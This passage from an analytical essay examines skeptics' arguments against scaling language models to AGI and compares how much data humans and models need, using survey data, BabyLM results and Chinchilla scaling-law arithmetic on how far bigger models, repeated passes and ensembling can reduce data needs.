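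LeCun's evidence is that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, or a robot that does a new task without training for it. I find the comparison with cars less informative than it sounds, because level 5 describes where a car can drive, not how quickly it learned, and the teenager has already spent 16 years seeing and moving. It does show that AI's physical skills lag behind its language skills. That may be because language models are the wrong tool, as LeCun thinks, or because robots have had much less data to learn from.

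He would be wrong if a system built around a language model could operate an unfamiliar robot in an unfamiliar house after a few hours of practice. If a world model did this first, he would be right about language models. The wide reading of scaling could still be correct, provided the world model had learned by gradient descent.

LeCun also disputes Sutskever's comparison of people with models. Sutskever says a 15-year-old has received a tiny fraction as much data as a model gets in pretraining, but LeCun says a four-year-old has already learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from text. If LeCun is right, people may learn so well because they have a better source of data, not because they are more efficient learners.

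### Sutton: imitation is the wrong way to learn

In a September 2025 interview, Rich Sutton argued that language models learn from human writing what a person would say, but never find out what happens as a result. An animal tries things throughout its life, sees whether they worked, and adjusts. Sutton thinks pretraining gives a model no way to tell a good action from a bad one, because it has no goal in the world.

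RL on reasoning partly answers this objection, since the model learns from its own attempts. The new proofs of 2026 can't have been copied from people, because nobody had written them. But this kind of RL starts from a model that has already imitated a huge amount of human text, and the learning stops when the company releases the model.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, makes a similar argument about robots in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It argues that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video, because it can't test its ideas about causes. This is an objection to LeCun's approach to the extent that his systems learn by watching. In the same chapter, AAAI found no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents that match people.

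Sutton expects systems that learn mainly from experience to overtake those that start from human text. So far, the leading models all start from text. If that remains true until AGI is reached, he will have been wrong about imitating human text, even if learning from experience produces most of the later progress.

### Marcus and Russell: networks lack abstraction

Marcus's main complaint is that models are unreliable. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which he distinguishes from comprehension. He also regards these laws as observations that could stop holding at any time. His example in 2025 was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that used 15 times the computation of Grok 2. It gave Marcus a confident account of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Montana that never happened.

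Marcus traces this unreliability to a lack of abstraction. In his research from around 2000, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1101, it gets the last digit wrong. Most people would have concluded from the same examples that the output equals the input. He takes this to mean that AI needs built-in symbols, like the variables in algebra, that can stand for anything. However, "copy the input" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the training data equally well, so the network's answer reflects a different prior from ours rather than a logical error.

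Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the AAAI report, gave Live Science a related explanation in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He said that today's methods all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers. He argued that circuits represent many concepts poorly and have to approximate them with something like a huge lookup table, which takes a vast amount of data to fill.

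To tell whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, a lookup table needs 1,024 rows for ten digits and over a million for twenty. A short program that switches its answer each time it reads a 1 works at any length. Russell's real-world example is that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs by exploiting gaps in what the programs have learned. The argument is weaker against reasoning models, which run the same circuit again for every token they write, so they can carry out a procedure step by step. It would fail if a network could learn such a procedure from a few short examples and apply it reliably at any length.

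Marcus's position is harder to test. Current models write programs and run them, and he has said this vindicates combining networks with symbols. That may be fair, but then he has no argument against the wide reading, because the network learned to use those symbols by gradient descent. His remedy also conflicts with Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, because it would build in one of the researchers' ideas of how thinking works.

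### Hassabis: scale fully, but expect to need more

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is only a partial skeptic. In December 2025 he said that companies must push scaling to the maximum, since it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer would be needed, because current systems do brilliantly at some hard problems but still lack continual learning and consistent long-term planning.

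Almost any outcome would fit that statement, but Hassabis has been more definite about timing. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to test whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Far less text existed in 1911, so the system would have to be inventive and learn from less data.

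### Which skeptical predictions have failed?

The record since 2022 is mixed, and it is worse for claims that models would never do some particular thing.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed by 2023, when chatbots could answer such questions |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Failed as a forecast of stalled progress. Larger pretraining alone did turn out not to be enough |
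| LeCun, 2023: errors accumulate, so long answers go wrong | Failed |
| Russell, 2025: gains since GPT-4 are incremental and expensive | Failed on "incremental" |
| Marcus, 2025: extra reasoning time will help in mathematics and coding but is unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world | Partly failed. Agents now complete many freelance projects, but the largest gains are still where programs can check answers |
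| Marcus, 2025: scaling will not cure hallucination | Still holds |
| LeCun, repeated in 2026: no car or robot learns a new physical skill as quickly as a person | Still holds |

LeCun's argument about errors is mathematically correct, but it wrongly assumes that a model can't recover from its mistakes. If each token has a chance *e* of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, and the errors are independent, then the chance of getting through *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an *e* of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now do work that needs far longer outputs than that. They can notice a mistake, for instance when a program they wrote doesn't run, and go back to fix it.

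Hallucination has proved harder to reduce. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) put the figure at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model can lower its figure by admitting ignorance more often, so the figure doesn't measure how much the model knows. But such a wide gap suggests that training choices matter at least as much as size, which supports Marcus's doubts about scale but not his view that networks need built-in symbols.

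Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, and Waymo's had driven more than 100 million miles by mid-2025. This shows that machines can drive successfully, but it doesn't address the claim about learning speed.

### How many researchers are skeptical?

The claim that most experts doubt scaling usually rests on a survey that accompanied the AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Of the 475 participants, 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Another 19% came from companies, as the AI researcher Teun van der Weij noted, so the people building the largest models were a small share of the respondents.

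The 76% figure may not apply to all 475 participants, because they chose which themes to answer questions about. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI, for example. People with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose the AGI theme.

The wording is also ambiguous, because "current AI approaches" could mean today's specific methods or anything trained by gradient descent. Someone who expects AGI to need one more invention as important as the transformer could answer "unlikely" and still think a system trained by gradient descent could reach it. Live Science added to the confusion by describing the question as being about large language models, which is narrower than what AAAI asked.

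The respondents leaned toward Marcus's view of the remedy. The Decoder reported that more than 60% thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

The survey is now old. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and AAAI published it in March 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Respondents therefore answered before GPT-5 and the results of 2026. I would treat the 76% as mostly academic opinion from when reasoning models were new, and a survey today might give a different number.

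### Who is looking for an alternative?

Investors have put billions of dollars into finding what is missing. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In August 2026, amid rumors of a first model, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) pointed out that SSI had published no research in its first two years. One investor had said SSI planned to release the model that month, but no release appears to have followed.

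Sutskever told Patel that SSI didn't need the largest computers to prove its ideas, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 AI chips of the 2017 generation. SSI is still seeking plenty of computing power, and in July 2026 it got access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026).

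Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study on October 29, 2026. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that they say it shows a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. This is evidence that size can't make up for the wrong data, at least by the study's measure. It doesn't show that the small model can do more useful work, or that AGI needs something other than gradient descent.

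Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, is the most open about wanting to change the learning method. It is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It first raised $180 million, then another $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). There are no published results yet that explain this valuation.

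Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation because he thought OpenAI no longer prioritized this kind of fundamental research. He was seeking $500 million to $1 billion to build models that learn continuously from experience and need 100 times less data than current models. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. If that estimate is right, models that met Core Automation's target would still need at least 1,000 times as much data as a person.

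## How much less data do people need?

Published estimates of how much less data people need range from about 1,000-fold to a million-fold, and Flapping Airplanes' estimate is at the top of that range. The estimates differ because they count different things. Few compare learners that started from the same place or reached the same level.

### How many words does a person take in?

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates upper and lower bounds on how much language people experience. Children in talkative surroundings hear about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and about 200 million by age 20. A keen reader could reach 400 million. Children who grow up with little talk around them hear about a tenth as much, or 6 million words by age five and 30 million by 20, but they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

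GPT-3 was trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, on more than a trillion. Frank therefore put the gap between models and people at 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold. According to BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard, which falls within Frank's range.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel estimates a larger gap, close to a million-fold. He assumes people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood, and compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train the leading models.

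| Person | Model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keen reader at 20, 400 million words | GPT-3, 500 billion tokens | About 1,000 |
| 13-year-old, under 100 million words | Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion tokens | Over 10,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears little talk, 6 million words | Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion tokens | About 230,000 |
| Adult, 200 million words | A 2026 model with 100 trillion tokens | About 500,000 |

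All of these ratios depend on how much text a company chose to use, which may be much more than it needed. A training set of 100 trillion tokens is 200 times larger than GPT-3's, but that doesn't mean learning methods became 200 times worse. The models also learned far more than any person knows, including dozens of languages and most programming languages. A fair comparison would measure how much text a person and a model each need to reach the same level at one skill.

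### What can a model learn from a child's share of text?

The BabyLM competition comes closer to that comparison. Entrants may train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and go through them no more than ten times. The organizers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

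Language models can learn grammar from surprisingly little text. The usual test checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs in a single detail. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on trillions of tokens.

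The entries in the same competition, which were trained on child-sized amounts of text, fell short of both Llama and people on broader tests of language understanding and did little better than guessing on world knowledge. They also couldn't learn reliably from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues point to earlier research in which the circuits for this appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A paper at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

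Models trained on 10 million words of the 2026 data show a similar split. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports that they scored 69% to 70% on grammar but only 50% to 51% on world knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the 2026 multilingual leaderboard was 80.75% in early May.

Gradient descent can learn much of grammar from roughly as many words as a person encounters, so the million-fold ratio is misleading for grammar. For world knowledge and learning from examples, these experiments found a real shortfall. It may be smaller than it looks, because the models are tiny (the organizers' standard one has about 120 million parameters) and a company with far more computation might train a better model on the same words.

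Children also learn about the world by looking at it. Pictures haven't helped BabyLM models much so far, but the evidence is limited. The 2025 category for text and images drew one entry, which scored below the organizers' own models. The organizers think the image data they supplied may have limited performance.

### Does vision close the gap?

LeCun counts what a child sees as well as what it hears. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his latest estimate, from November. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That makes about 115 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A large language model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. By this count, the child has received slightly more data than the model.

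An earlier estimate gave the child a much larger lead over language models. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that the models' training text totals 20 terabytes, so the child had about 50 times as much data.

Measurements of the retina support the newer figure. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) estimates that the roughly 100,000 output cells of a guinea pig's retina transmit 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many cells, so it would transmit roughly 10 million bits a second, as Live Science reported. That is 1.25 megabytes a second, or 72 terabytes by age four. The second eye adds little because both eyes see mostly the same scene. The estimate assumes that the cells send independent information, so the true figure could be lower.

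The total also depends heavily on where in the visual system we measure. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) cites an estimate of about a billion bits a second for the light receptors in one eye. *The restless brain* gives only a million bits a second leaving the retina, of which 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex.

| Where the data is counted | Bits per second | Total by age four |
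| --- | --- | --- |
| Light receptors of one eye | 1 billion | 7,200 terabytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun in 2026 | 16 million | 115 terabytes |
| One retina, scaled up from guinea pigs | 10 million | 72 terabytes |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 7 terabytes |
| Reaching the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 0.07 terabytes |

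Depending on the row, a child has a hundred times more data than a language model or a thousand times less. None of the rows measures how much of the data is useful. An hour of staring at a wall provides as many bytes as an hour of watching a football match. LeCun accepts that visual data is redundant but thinks it is rich in information about how the world works, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

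Patel's better objection is that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, yet she earned a university degree and wrote several books. If human intelligence came from terabytes of video, this should have been impossible. The senses may still matter, because Keller could handle things and feel what happened, and people may learn more from a little of that kind of data than from hours of watching.

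Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This claim is less convincing, because a child in a signing family can get as much language as a hearing child.

### Is a teenager an untrained driver?

LeCun and Patel say that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, over 300,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software.

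Patel says that the companies needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data even if we count the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, which taught skills such as predicting what people will do. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's mileage would take about 3,700 times as long to drive, which fits Patel's range, but Waymo's would take only about 75 times as long.

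Mileage is a rough measure of training data, because much of it comes from ordinary use of the cars and both companies also train in simulation. The cars also need to drive better than new teenage drivers, who crash far more often than experienced ones. And the network has to run on a computer in the car, so it must be far smaller than a brain.

A fairer test would give a general learning system the equivalent of 16 years of video, games and books, followed by 20 hours of driving lessons. If any known method could produce a competent driver this way, using it would probably have been easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. This suggests part of the gap is real, although we can't tell how much comes from the learning method and how much from the size of the network.

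Games give similarly large ratios. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play. DeepMind then ran 12 training processes for 44 days, and their reported speed implies about 13,300 years of play in total. Someone who practices for 10,000 hours has played for just over one year. But that person knew what an army, a wall and an ambush were before starting, while AlphaStar began with random parameters.

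### How much is prior knowledge worth?

Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a video game by giving them disguised versions of it. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

The original game took people 1.8 minutes on average. When plain colored blocks replaced the key, the spikes and the other objects, it took 4.3 minutes. Adding decoy blocks to hide where the real objects were raised the time to 7.7 minutes. Changing the direction of gravity in the original raised it to only about 3 minutes. When all the visual cues about objects were hidden at once, people took 20 minutes and died about 40 times, compared with 3 times in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the game.

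These changes might have made the game harder for any learner. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested an RL agent on a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, or where they were, made no significant difference to the agent, because it had no knowledge of objects to begin with. The agent did take nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network tends by design to treat similar parts of an image the same way.

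This knowledge seems to explain only part of the gap. In an easy game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, a ratio of 1,300. Disguising the objects with new textures doubled the number of actions people needed but hardly affected the agent, so the ratio fell to about 600. In the hardest version of the main game, people needed 20 minutes, or roughly 60,000 actions at 3,000 a minute. The agent needed more than 60 times as many for a much easier game.

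We can't attribute all of that remainder to a better learning method, because people still knew that things fall, that the left key moves a character left, and that games have goals. Many people also gave up on the hardest version, so the 20-minute figure may be too low, and RL agents have become much more efficient since 2018. So the experiment doesn't show whether knowledge accounts for the whole gap.

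Prior knowledge can also hurt people's performance. In another small game, people went straight to a princess they took to be the goal, and reaching her ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and earned almost four times as much.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A newborn isn't a blank slate either, so perhaps evolution did for people what pretraining does for models. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so each takes 2 bits to store and the whole genome takes about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses a whole byte per letter.) *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound for the brain of 10^14 connections at about 5 bits each, or roughly 60 terabytes. That is 80,000 times the size of the genome, so evolution can't have specified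 each connection separately.

But 750 megabytes is still a lot of room. It could hold a language model with 375 million parameters at 16 bits each, three times the size of BabyLM's standard model, although the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. Compact instructions can also produce complex abilities. A newborn foal walks within hours, with almost no practice, so its genes must specify much of the necessary wiring.

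Frank describes two ways evolution might speed up learning. Babies might be born with core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or their brains might be structured to acquire this knowledge quickly. Patel favors something closer to the second idea. He thinks evolution produced good settings for learning, such as how fast to learn and what objectives to pursue, and that each person's brain then does its own training.

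Evolution may have mostly given people knowledge, which pretraining could also give models. Or it may have mostly given them good objectives, wiring and learning rules, which in AI come from researchers' design choices rather than from a training run. Of those three, only a different learning rule would fall outside the wide reading of scaling, because gradient descent could use better objectives and wiring.

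### How much data does one more skill take?

Patel's strongest argument is that neither evolution nor childhood explains why a model that has already learned from most of the internet should need so much data for its next skill. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies employ at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem.

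Patel sees the same pattern in robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a system that learned from 211 million frames of demonstrations. At 30 frames a second, that would be about 2,000 hours, or 20 hours per task. One task was turning on a radio, which a person can learn in far less time. The system scored 0.371 out of 1 on the 50 tasks that also appeared in the previous year's contest. However, it was trained on a much narrower range of data than a leading language model, so these results are stronger evidence about robotics than about trained models in general.

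The opposing view is that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that models learn quickly once they are well trained. A trained model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Proponents of this view argue that companies have used so much data because text was plentiful and using less was not very profitable. They expect the rest of the gap to shrink as researchers add known ingredients such as world models, better rewards and continual learning.

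Both sides can point to real cases because they measure different kinds of learning. Patel counts the data companies use to change a model's parameters until it does a job reliably. His opponents count the examples a trained model needs in its input. A model that learns a notation from its input loses it by the next conversation unless someone supplies the example again.

Each side's evidence also has a weakness. The amount companies spend on data doesn't show how little they could manage with. A company with millions of customers may pay for another thousand examples to remove a few errors, which no one does when training an employee. On the other side, a new programming tool usually resembles many tools in the training data, so learning it quickly is only weak evidence that a model can learn something unlike its training data.

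Tests with unfamiliar rules give mixed results. In *BabyTheorist* (2026), AI systems must work out the rules of an artificial world just by watching it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% to 64% on the first of eight levels, below the 80% needed to pass. An ordinary reinforcement learning program passed all eight levels in one of the simpler settings when it started with the world's basic operations, so much of the difficulty seems to be finding the right concepts. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system can act and see what happens, the newer GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person.

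A better test would be to teach educated adults and trained models a skill that is new to both, using the same lessons, and judge them by the same standard. Both groups should also be retested a month later, when a model whose parameters hadn't changed could rely only on its notes.

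## Can bigger models or more computation replace data?

A larger model learns more from each token than a smaller one, so a company that runs short of data can build a larger model. It can also spend more computation on the text it already has, for example by training on it many times. Both methods reduce the amount of data needed, but the reduction so far is much smaller than most estimates of the gap between how much data models and people need.

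### How much data could an infinitely large model save?

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model from the same work:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*a* + *B* / *D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can always predict the next word. *A* / *N*^*a* is the extra loss from having too few parameters to capture every pattern in text. *B* / *D*^*b* is the extra loss from having too little training data.

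A larger model shrinks only the middle term, which limits how much data it can save. The limit follows in five steps:

1. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so on a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% less data.
2. That trade lowers the size term by *a*% of its value and raises the data term by *b*% of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel, so *a* × size term = *b* × data term.
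3. The size term is therefore *b*/*a* times the data term, and the two together are 1 + *b*/*a* times the data term.
4. An infinitely large model has no size term. Its data term can grow to 1 + *b*/*a* times the old value before the loss is any worse.
5. Using *s* times less data multiplies the data term by *s*^*b*. Setting *s*^*b* equal to 1 + *b*/*a* gives *s* = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, *b*/*a* is 0.2849 / 0.3392 = 0.840 and 1/*b* is 3.51, so the saving is (1 + 0.840)^3.51, or about 8.5-fold.

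Those constants are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues fitted a third set to a different text collection in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), assuming that *a* and *b* were equal. All three sets give similar answers:

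| Constants from | *a* | *b* | 1 + *b*/*a* | Data saved by infinite size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 1.840 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 2.052 | 7.1-fold |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 2.000 | 7.1-fold |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds the saving to about tenfold and compares it with a human advantage of thousands to millions. He concludes that larger models can't make up the difference and that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". He also says that other constants wouldn't change the result, and the arithmetic supports him. If *a* and *b* are equal, a thousandfold saving would need a *b* of about 0.10, since 2^10 is 1,024, but the fitted values are around 0.3.

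Most of the limited saving comes from the first increases in size. These figures use the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues:

| Model size | Data needed for the same loss | Training computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times larger | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times more |
| 100 times larger | 5.3 times less | 19 times more |
| 1,000 times larger | 6.3 times less | 160 times more |
| Infinite | 7.1 times less | Infinite |

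The calculation starts from a model with the best split between parameters and data, about 20 tokens per parameter. Many companies train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio in current practice as high as 2,000. By the same formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens would have the same loss as an infinitely large model trained on 91 billion tokens, about 175 times less data. Much of the data used to train small models therefore makes up for their size. Enlarging the largest models would save less data. Patel's rough figures of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens work out to 20 tokens per parameter, where the sevenfold limit applies.

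### Does the formula apply to this question?

The models of Hoffmann and colleagues never ran out of text, so they saw each passage about once. The data term therefore combines the effects of too little text and too few training steps. Training on the same text again adds steps without adding text. The sevenfold limit applies to making models bigger, and doesn't measure how much less data a company could need if it used more computation in other ways.

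The formula may also fail at extreme sizes. The original models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, where losses were up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar computation. An infinitely large model would have the fewest possible tokens per parameter. If those five runs are typical, making models larger without changing how they train would save even less data than the formula implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the formula's recommended split of a computing budget between parameters and tokens is robust, but only for ordinary ratios of the two.

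A deeper problem is that the formula compares models at equal loss, while estimates of the human advantage don't. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), Gwern points out that even GPT-2, from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most real tasks. Gwern's 2020 essay had put people ahead of models at predicting text, so the comparison is not settled. If the newer view is right, a person who has read 200 million words would have a higher loss than a model trained on trillions. We then can't subtract the sevenfold saving from a gap of thousands, because only the saving is measured at equal loss.

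Gwern suggests that people may predict the important tokens better than models do. A learner that did this could match a person's competence even with a fairly high loss, and might need much less data than the formula implies. Patel is right that larger models trained in the usual way can't reach the same loss with a thousandth of the data. But the formula describes only one training recipe and one measure of performance, so it is only weak evidence that people use a different learning algorithm.

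### Is the brain just a larger model?

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger than a model with 5 trillion parameters. Some people therefore hope that models 10 or 100 times larger would learn from as little data as humans do.

The Chinchilla law gives little support for the idea that bigger models can replace data. A model 20 times larger would still need about a quarter as much data. Counting only the parameters that a model uses at one time makes the brain look larger by comparison, but hardly changes the result. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only 104.2 billion of them for each token, according to the newsletter erogol. The brain has 960 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters in use, a difference that would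 reduce the data needed about sixfold.

A synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter. Gwern mentions neuroscience results that people take to mean each synapse is worth thousands of parameters. But under the formula, increasing size can't cut the data needed by more than about sevenfold, so this uncertainty is less serious than whether a formula fitted to language models applies to brains.

Comparisons between brains also suggest that size explains only part of human ability. Gwern points out that ravens and parrots are remarkably intelligent despite their small brains, and that some people do well after losing a whole hemisphere in childhood. A bird's brain is also built differently from ours, so these cases don't show that size is useless. Animals also have a good reason to have large brains relative to the amount they learn from, because they can grow more connections but are limited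 to one lifetime of experience.

### How far can the same text go?

The simplest way to get more from a fixed collection of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for about four passes, after which its value faded. In their formula, each further pass helps less than the one before, but none makes the model worse.

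In practice, too much repetition makes a model worse, because it starts to memorize its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty to the Chinchilla law to account for this:

penalty = *P* × extra passes × parameters / distinct tokens

*P* is a constant from the fit. The penalty grows with the size of the model, which is a problem when training a huge model on a small amount of text. But Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cuts the penalty by about 70%. Weight decay pulls every parameter toward zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize.

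Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens with no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, more passes over the data or more parameters eventually made the models worse. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it, models kept improving as they got larger. Extrapolating this trend to infinite size gave a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model with ordinary settings.

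They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random parameters or sees the text in a different order, so it may learn patterns that the others miss. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the projected limit for a single model. The projected loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17, and the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. Among the ensembles they actually trained, one of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the ordinary recipe.

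Running five models takes five times as much computation as running one, but a company can avoid most of the extra computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

One of their experiments bears on Patel's complaint that trained models still need too much data for each new skill. They trained an already pretrained model on more mathematics text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly better than a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of the saving comes from better settings and repeated passes over the text, which raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8% on the 4 billion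 tokens. The 73-billion-token run didn't have those improvements. Even 4 billion tokens is about 3 billion words, far more than any student reads.

### How much has the Slowrun saved?

In a public challenge called the NanoGPT Slowrun, entrants train models on 100 million tokens with no limit on computation, and the lowest loss wins. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

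By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had raised this to 12.9-fold. Its method repeatedly raises and then lowers the learning rate, which sets how large each step of gradient descent is. Large steps move the network toward a different solution, which small steps then refine. The method saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the previous copy's predictions, and a final calculation sets how much weight each copy gets in the ensemble.

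The size of the saving depends on the baseline, a set of small models called nanochat. Mandal and colleagues look up how many tokens nanochat needs to reach the same loss, then divide by 100 million. Doing the same for some of their simpler runs shows where the saving comes from:

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Tokens nanochat needs | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nanochat | 4.73 | 100 million | None |
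| One larger model, one pass | 3.80 | 230 million | 2.3-fold |
| One larger model, four passes | 3.37 | 400 million | 4-fold |
| Eight models, 32 passes each | 3.05 | 1 billion | 10-fold |
| *q0*, 960 passes in total | 2.99 | 1.29 billion | 12.9-fold |

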